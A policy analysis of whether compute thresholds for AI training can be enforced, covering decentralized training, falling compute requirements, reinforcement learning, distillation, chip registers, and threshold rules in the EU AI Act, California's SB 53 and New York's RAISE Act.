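Both kinds have to solve the same engineering problem of training one model across separate sites. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Each site calculates how the parameters should change, the sites exchange and average these updates, and all of them apply the average so the copies stay identical. Training repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times or more. If the sites didn't exchange updates, each would end up with a separate model trained on only a fraction of the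 data.

The updates are about as large as the model, so sending them over a slow connection greatly slows training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

Large companies can spread a training run across distant sites by paying for dedicated optical fibre. An Epoch AI study describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Companies do this because few places can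 supply several gigawatts of power. Spreading the run in Epoch's example would not hide it, because every site would draw at least 300 megawatts.

Volunteers can't lay fibre, so their machines have to exchange less data. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates. This cuts communication by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality. Participants can also compress the updates, or send them while they continue training.

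These savings make training less efficient, because copies of the model that train separately diverge. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as in a single data centre. *Agora* (2026) describes a different approach that splits the model among the participants. Pluralis Research, a company that develops such methods, used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer hardware. The run took 40 days and was 63 per cent as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre.

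### How far volunteer training has come

Training the Agora model took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, using the usual estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs over the internet had used up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2025, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (2026) has since reported a larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. On standard tests, the model is competitive with similarly sized models trained in ordinary data centres, though differences in training data make the comparison rough.

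The compute used for training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading developers. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because although the method works, computers are hard to recruit. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, simulated proteins and at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, runs on hardware worth about $30 billion. The same sum spent on AI chips and buildings would support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet training could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

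Whether dispersed training can break a strict cap depends on how close it comes to the cap, not to the frontier. The dispersed runs that Epoch AI counted in 2025 were a thousand times smaller than Grok 4, but the largest would have reached 10^24 FLOP with less than twice the compute. The network that trained Covenant-72B performed about 9 × 10^17 effective operations per second when Epoch AI measured it. At that rate it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days and 10^25 in a little over four months. Volunteers could therefore already exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, though a threshold of 10^26 still seems safe from them for a while.

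These projects recruit in public, so regulators would have no trouble finding them. They show that training over ordinary internet connections works, but not that it could be done secretly. A regulator would still have to decide whom to hold responsible when hundreds of people in many countries each contribute a few machines.

### Does distributed training end compute thresholds?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in late 2024 that large compute might be hidden or dispersed. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball considers rules that would require data centres to identify any customer who rents enough compute to train a large model. Under such a rule, people would know exactly how much compute they could use at one facility without an identity check. Someone could spread a run across enough facilities to stay below the threshold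 at each, and no single provider would see the whole run.

Ball also argued that incentives favour distributed training. Large companies want to spread their power demand, start-ups and universities want to pool their scarce chips, and Chinese developers want to make the most of limited hardware. An advance that would benefit almost everyone in a field is likely to come. But Ball thought it unclear whether training would ever work across different companies' data centres or different types of chip. The Agora run, which used a changing mixture of privately owned machines, has since removed some of that doubt, at least for small models.

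Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* takes the opposite view, though the "yet" at the end of its full title limits the claim to the present. Pre-training involves billions of small updates, and the chips normally have to exchange them several times a second. This makes it inefficient to spread the chips across distant sites, and so far the most capable models still come from a few enormous, highly visible ones.

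A better answer to Ball is that the argument defeats only limits on what a customer may rent at a single facility, which are easy to get around. Spreading a training run across fifty buildings does not evade a limit on the total compute used to train a model, because 10^26 FLOP is the same amount wherever it is performed. The American rule of November 2026 is an attempt to close the single-facility gap by adding up the capacity of linked data centres. Shavit's inspections also work when the chips are in several places, provided that every chip is on the register.

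But even a well-written rule needs someone to notice violations, and Ball's worry has more force here. Scher and Thiergart expect that clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may not be able to exempt them. Harack and colleagues assume that dispersed training will work with little loss, and conclude that any serious agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Epoch AI is much less worried about frontier models, but accepts that training over the internet limits how small a model regulators can control by watching large data centres.

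MIRI found in 2026 that the draft treaty's original wording had left it feasible to escape monitoring by deliberately dispersing compute, but concluded that a tighter definition and the treaty's other safeguards would very probably expose such an operation. Dispersal makes large compute less visible, but an evader still has to acquire the same number of chips, or more to make up for lost efficiency.

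### Registering chips instead of looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments track chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a backup. Several small data centres can work together as one large one, but each chip has to come from one of a few factories. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors could watch the key machines in these factories by video and record who holds each chip at every stage, from the uncut silicon wafer to the final owner. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would have to explain why.

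A register of chips makes dispersal much less useful, because 10,000 missing chips would show up in the count whether they were in one place or a hundred. But governments would never find some of the chips sold before the register began, and they would have to keep it accurate as owners resold, moved and scrapped their hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest that future chips could confirm their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. That works only if nobody can extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself.

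Cluster thresholds are a second line of defence. MIRI has added a memory limit to the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold, so a group also needs to register if its chips have more memory in total than 16 H100s, even if they are slower. Memory is a sensible measure because a model has to fit into it during training. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to much larger runs, so the true figure could be quite different.

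Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors also limit the data flowing in and out of each group of declared chips. Answering users' questions takes far less communication with the outside world than joining a distributed training run, so a limit could allow a chatbot to work but make joint training impractically slow. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. However, the limit would become less effective as low-communication training methods improved, and it would have to be lowered.

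### Rewards and inspections

Whistleblowers could expose a dispersed project as well as a concentrated one, because someone has to install and maintain the machines wherever they are. As a rough estimate using the sampling formula, if each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a project with 287 insiders has a 94 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 20 has an 18 per cent chance. If each person's chance were 5 per cent, the smaller project's chance of exposure would be 64 per cent, so rewards for reporting could make the most difference where the other methods are weakest.

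Wasil and colleagues take the US Securities and Exchange Commission as their model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a settlement of $415 million and awards of $83 million. An international agreement couldn't copy this directly, because a government caught breaking a treaty is unlikely to pay a fine. The other members would have to fund the reward and, more importantly, offer the whistleblower's family somewhere safe to live. Baker and colleagues also recommend regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, since a state could otherwise stop its employees from contacting inspectors.

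A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it. MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States and China demand access to any site they suspect, as well as to sites chosen at random. A refusal would count as evidence of cheating. Random visits are unlikely to find a small cluster in a large country, so the inspections' value depends almost entirely on how good the information behind them is.

All these remedies become more intrusive as the threshold falls. Shavit leaves personal computers out of the scheme because policing them would mean surveillance of private citizens, which Shavit considers unacceptable. The draft treaty doesn't cover personal computers either, but it would require a university department with 17 H100s to register them and let inspectors monitor their use.

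## How falling compute requirements shrink the tolerable leak

A compute threshold is fixed, but the models just below it improve every year as developers find better training methods and data. Training with 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. A cap that once allowed only harmless models may therefore come to allow dangerous ones, and a stock of leaked chips that was once too small to train one may become large enough without growing. In the leakage formula, the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

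*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the training of the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The strongest models may be exceptions. But if Biden's order were still in force, its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released this year.

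### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, and usually measure it by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance. Policy papers often cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the requirement halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports this as 2.83-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period studied. Scher and Thiergart round the rate to threefold a year and give the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 two years later.

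Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. Barnett cites estimates published from 2024 to 2026 that range from threefold to 60-fold.

Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall depend heavily on which models researchers compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of ability and looks for later ones that match earlier ones with less compute. If two equally capable models come out a month apart and the second took a fifth of the compute, a careless calculation gives an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. The paper also holds compute roughly fixed and measures the gain in ability, but the results still range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale a year, with a median of around 0.4. Developers differ so much in efficiency that comparing any two of them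 is a poor way to measure progress over time.

### Better methods and larger runs

Some of the measured progress comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer that language models use today, and later corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, so the savings kept growing, and in a study that tracks progress by date, they would look like a steady stream of inventions.

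This helps enforcement, because an evader with few chips gains less from methods that work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with made-up numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A ban on large runs would also stop developers from making further gains that depend on scale, so progress below the cap would probably be slower than the historical threefold.

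A blog post from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and puts the gains in core learning methods since 2018, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance, at less than tenfold in total. It checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The post suggests this might break down into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware and eightfold from better data.

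Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than the headline rate. The breakdown is a guess by someone who claims no expertise, but it shows how easily a fall in cost can be mistaken for a fall in FLOP. It also attributes much of the reduction to data, and a well-chosen dataset probably helps someone with a hundred chips as much as someone with a hundred thousand.

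### The acceleration of 2026

Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is a form of loss that measures how badly a model predicts the next token, in this case after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

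*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A developer can lower its loss with better methods or with more compute. The scores alone don't separate the two, so they don't show that compute requirements now fall seven times as fast. If OpenAI only used more compute, its new models are further above the threshold and the rule works as before, but if it found better methods, other developers may soon match those models while staying below the threshold.

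OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar but less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. The scores fit this explanation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Part of the steep fall is therefore probably OpenAI catching up with its own trend.

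Even so, compute requirements could start to fall faster. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Scher and Thiergart gave the same warning earlier, arguing that improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early.

### The shrinking leak

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, or 11,600 H100s running for 100 days. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach the same ability in later years if compute requirements fall at each of four rates. These are the 1.7-fold rate implied by the nanochat breakdown, the historical threefold rate, and the sixfold and 60-fold rates at the top of the two published ranges.

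| Years from now | 1.7-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,600 | 11,600 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 1 | 6,800 | 3,900 | 1,900 | 190 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,300 | 320 | 3 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 430 | 54 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 143 | 9 | 1 |

If compute requirements fall threefold a year, 5,000 leaked H100s that are too few today will be more than enough in a year. A Chinese vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips. If those were H100s, in four years they could train in 100 days a model that would take 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP today, nearly three times the compute of Grok 4.

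Sixfold is a plausible current rate, though nobody has established it. If it held for four years, nine chips would be enough, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people own unregistered. The 60-fold column shows what the most extreme estimate implies, but there is little reason to think such a rate could last or would apply in full to a handful of chips.

The tolerable leak shrinks even faster as a share of the world's chips. If the requirement falls threefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the tolerable percentage falls 7.8-fold a year. It would go from 0.06 per cent to less than 0.00002 per cent in four years.

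### Reinforcement learning

All of these rates depend on training compute being a fair measure of what went into a model. That was roughly true when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and AI policy writers at Google DeepMind. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise its scores.

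Compute used after pretraining can improve a model far more than the same amount used in pretraining. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

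Kaplan makes the same point about OpenAI's proposal to set limits on pretraining loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical loss, according to IT之家, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

The worrying evader is one who starts from a published model. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth of the compute that had gone into its base model. If the base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23. An evader who downloads the base model needs only the compute for the reinforcement learning, which is roughly 70 H100s for 100 days at the usual efficiency.

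This weakness may lessen over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would soon take up most of a developer's training budget, and a rule that counts compute from every stage would reflect it. The count was most misleading when reinforcement learning was new and used little compute. It will remain misleading if each operation of reinforcement learning keeps adding more ability than an operation of pretraining.

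### Extra computation in use

A finished model can also do better if it computes for longer on each question, tries many answers or uses tools such as a web browser. None of this adds to training compute. Epoch AI notes that o3 performs significantly better with tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes an existing model a much better programmer by connecting it to other software. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference while it is being used. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a measurement, but such a reduction would cut the 11,600 chips to 116.

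The gains from o1 combine both effects, since reinforcement learning taught the model to use longer thinking well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. It notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the two effects are hard to separate here too. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

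An evader can make up for less training compute by using more compute each time the model runs, but a small hidden cluster can supply that extra compute only if the evader needs just a few good answers.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and took 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one. Compute rules typically count the student's training but not the teacher's, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

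Distillation lets an evader benefit from chips that somebody else used legally, so a calculation based only on leaked chips will underestimate what the evader can build. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

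How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. An unnamed US official told Reuters, for the November 2026 story *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. All of these people have an interest in the answer or are close to someone who does. If the American official is right, tighter chip controls would do less to slow Chinese developers than their share of the world's compute suggests, and limits on access to American models would do more.

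Distillation is much less useful for getting ahead of everyone else, because a student mainly learns what its teacher can already do. Under a worldwide ban, nobody would be training stronger teachers, but an evader could still distil a model published before the ban and then improve the student with reinforcement learning.

### The case against thresholds, and the reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, her critique is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore what happens once a model is in use. On this view, regulators who set a threshold today would be trying to predict dangers that depend on methods nobody has invented yet.

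Dean Ball made a more economic argument the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, which works tolerably well because banks generally want to grow. Developers would try to use less compute even without a law, because compute costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters. Parameter count is not the same as training compute, since a small model can train on more data, but the downward direction is clear enough.

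In their response to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that the problems are real, but argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter. That defence works for a threshold that triggers tests, but not for a ban, which has no second stage.

Their other point, that cutting compute usually cuts ability, is a good answer to Ball for a single developer at a single moment, but a weaker one over several years. Leading developers did put much of the compute they saved into still larger runs, which kept the best models above the threshold, but they don't always do this. Transformer reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, and most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

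### A lasting gap and a fixed danger

Defenders of thresholds can also reply that efficiency gains help everyone. If every developer needs only a third as much compute each year for the same result, someone with a hundredth of the leader's chips still has a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. The leader gains more than smaller developers from methods that work better at large scale.

This is true, and for a government trying to stay ahead of a rival it is most of what matters. It doesn't help against a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability. An evader who has a hundredth of the leader's compute and never acquires another chip will reach the leader's present ability after

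ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2 years

at threefold a year, or 2.6 years at sixfold. If the leader's compute meanwhile grows fivefold a year, the gap in compute widens from 100-fold to more than 80,000-fold over those 4.2 years. The evader is further behind than ever and can still build the model that worried everyone at the start.

Whether the gap offers any protection depends on the danger. Being ahead may be enough in cybersecurity, because the leaders' better models might find and repair software flaws before a weaker model can exploit them. It is less likely to be enough if the weaker model can help design a pathogen, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute even if a better model designs it. And if the leaders have stopped developing models under a ban, they have no better models to defend with.

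### Moving the line

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If they keep improving at the historical rate, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep it at the level of ability that 10^26 FLOP achieves today. The table shows the consequences. The rents are calculated at constant chip prices, and the inspection figures are the number of inspections needed for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of that size among 20 million registered chips.

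| Years from now | Threshold | H100s for 100 days | Rough rent | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 11,600 | $60 million | 4,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,900 | $20 million | 12,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | $6.7 million | 36,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 430 | $2.2 million | 107,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 143 | $740,000 | 320,000 |

The rents would fall faster than this because hardware also improves. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which would bring the last figure down to about $260,000. In four years, a regulator would have to watch universities, small firms and well-funded criminals as well as large companies and governments. Each additional actor makes it more likely that at least one will secretly break a cap.

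There are also good reasons to raise a trigger threshold. Heim and Koessler mention that tests may show that the models just above it pose little risk, and that cheaper compute brings in small developers for whom the duties are a heavy burden. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the European threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews. The AI Act allows such changes but contains no formula for making them.

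Ball considered this choice a dilemma. If regulators keep raising the threshold, they cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon build equally capable models with compute below the threshold. If regulators leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. The dilemma is less serious when the duties are light. A small developer can manage to send a notification and run a standard set of tests, and the regulator can reserve close examination for models that do badly on them.

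OpenAI's proposed limits on loss would partly avoid the need to keep revising the compute threshold, because loss reflects better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and outside auditors inside the companies. These approaches suit developers who cooperate, because an inspector needs access to a model to measure its loss or test its abilities. A large cluster can be detected without that access, from its power use and from chips that are unaccounted for. Compute therefore remains the more useful quantity to measure against a secret project, as long as a dangerous model needs a lot of it.

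That period may be short. Barnett warns that compute controls would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophic model. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, it would drop from 11,600 H100s to one in eight and a half years. If it fell sixfold a year, that would take just over five years. Progress at small scale may well be slower, but lowering the threshold can't slow it further, which is why some proposals for a ban also restrict research into better methods.

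## Avoidance of thresholds that trigger legal duties

A developer can legally avoid a trigger threshold by using slightly less compute than the threshold, whereas breaking a worldwide training cap requires hidden chips. Trigger thresholds mostly apply to companies that sell AI models. These companies are few and known to regulators, and anyone can try their products. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls secret training by such a company "vanishingly unlikely", because few firms would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

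That seems right about secret training runs, but it is less reassuring about the totals that developers report. A developer can often lower its total, honestly or not, by choosing which operations to count, and outsiders have trouble checking the result. The main risks are therefore avoidance and miscounting, and both depend on how the rules are worded.

### The European rule

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of widespread harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

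The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the law on them. A developer has to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The developer can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to good safeguards. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

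Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. The margin is reasonable before training, when nobody knows the exact figure, and developers must keep tracking the total afterwards. But if an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can't tell from the estimate alone whether the model exceeds the threshold.

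A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The final model has used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the addition is only 31 per cent of the original, so neither company seems to have the heavier duties. The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative and could decide such a case differently.

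The guidelines also partly settle who is responsible when many people train a model together over the internet. If a consortium puts the model on the market, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

### The American rules

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

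New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring the act close to California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models.

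California and New York use the same figure as President Biden's executive order, whose reporting threshold probably never covered a model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above the threshold at the end of 2024. The first such model in Epoch AI's count appeared a month after President Trump revoked the order.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no compute threshold, though the bills' definitions could still contain one. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute directly, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI,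 require companies to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the most obvious.

Accounts of the FRONTIER Act's July version differ. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources, while *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that duties would depend on what a system can do. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the earlier June draft covered companies that had at least $500 million in revenue and had trained a frontier model. Under such a rule, compute would matter only if it were part of the definition of a frontier model.

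### Which operations count

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that can make a model more capable while adding little to its official training compute. Anyone drafting a threshold must decide how to treat each one.

| Technique | Does it count in the EU? | In California and New York? | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
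| Reuse of an earlier model, as in distillation | Not the teacher's training | The definitions don't mention it | Cover the student of any covered teacher, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Model expansion | Yes, both stages | Probably, as a "material modification" | Divide the threshold by 2, or by 5 to be cautious |
| Extra inference | No | No | Add the training compute that would have had the same effect |

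Fine-tuning is further training on selected data, and Biden's order didn't specify whether it counted. Pistillo and Villalobos don't want to count all of it, because it usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute and is extremely common. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama at the end of 2024. Their 15 per cent figure comes from a scaling law. Loss varies by about 1 per cent at random, so they look for a fall of 2 per cent before concluding that a model has improved. To achieve that fall, a developer has to multiply the training compute by

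0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4 per cent.

This derivation is weak because the scaling law describes additional pretraining, and reinforcement learning can achieve much more per operation. A 15 per cent rule would probably have excluded the training that turned GPT-4o into o1. It would have counted the training behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used about a fifth of its base model's compute. The same training by another company, however, would have fallen below the EU's one-third limit for modifiers. When developers work on their own models, counting all compute is simpler and safer, and the EU, California and New York now do so.

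Reuse is harder to handle because the compute savings vary so much. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, while another model used a fiftieth of the compute of the one it learned from. They also discuss kickstarting, in which trained agents guide a student that may surpass them, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier reinforcement learning. They suggest a rough tenfold allowance for all three techniques, which would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP for models trained with them.

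A rule that covers every model distilled from a covered model avoids this guesswork. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act had such a rule, but the amended definition doesn't. The rule would also cover small teams' projects, most of which a regulator would probably want to exempt. Six people built Orca, for example, by training it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A developer could also keep a powerful teacher off the market and sell only its student. California's law still covers the teacher if its training used more than 10^26 operations, because the duties include managing risks from internal use. In Europe, a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes essential to a product, but it is unclear whether training a student qualifies. The guidelines do count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, even for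 samples it discards.

Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. It saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. The largest saving is about fourfold, much less than the 41-fold difference in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among developers. Adjusting the threshold for expansion also sets an awkward precedent, because almost every advance in training saves compute and could justify a similar adjustment.

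Inference compute is the hardest to count because it is used after training and can vary with every question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. Under their proposed fix, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model if its developer let it use 10^14 FLOP per request.

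A regulator would have to know how much inference each customer can buy, and that amount might change after release. But avoiding a threshold by using more inference is expensive. If an answer normally costs a tenth of a cent, using a thousand times the compute raises the cost to a dollar. For a company with millions of users, training a larger model would soon be cheaper.

### Splitting a training run

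*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares splitting a training run among cloud accounts to splitting bank transactions to stay under a reporting limit. American law makes it a crime to split a cash deposit to avoid a report, even if the money was obtained legally. The paper concludes that cloud providers could probably detect split training runs if they shared records of large jobs.

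A compute rule can do something similar by counting training compute cumulatively. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP in March and continues with another 6 × 10^24 in April, the total for the AI Act is 1.2 × 10^25, however many cloud providers it used. Splitting the training would otherwise be avoidance, but under this rule a developer that leaves out March has made a false report, which is evasion. Cloud records are then mainly useful for checking developers' reports.

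### What a developer gains and loses

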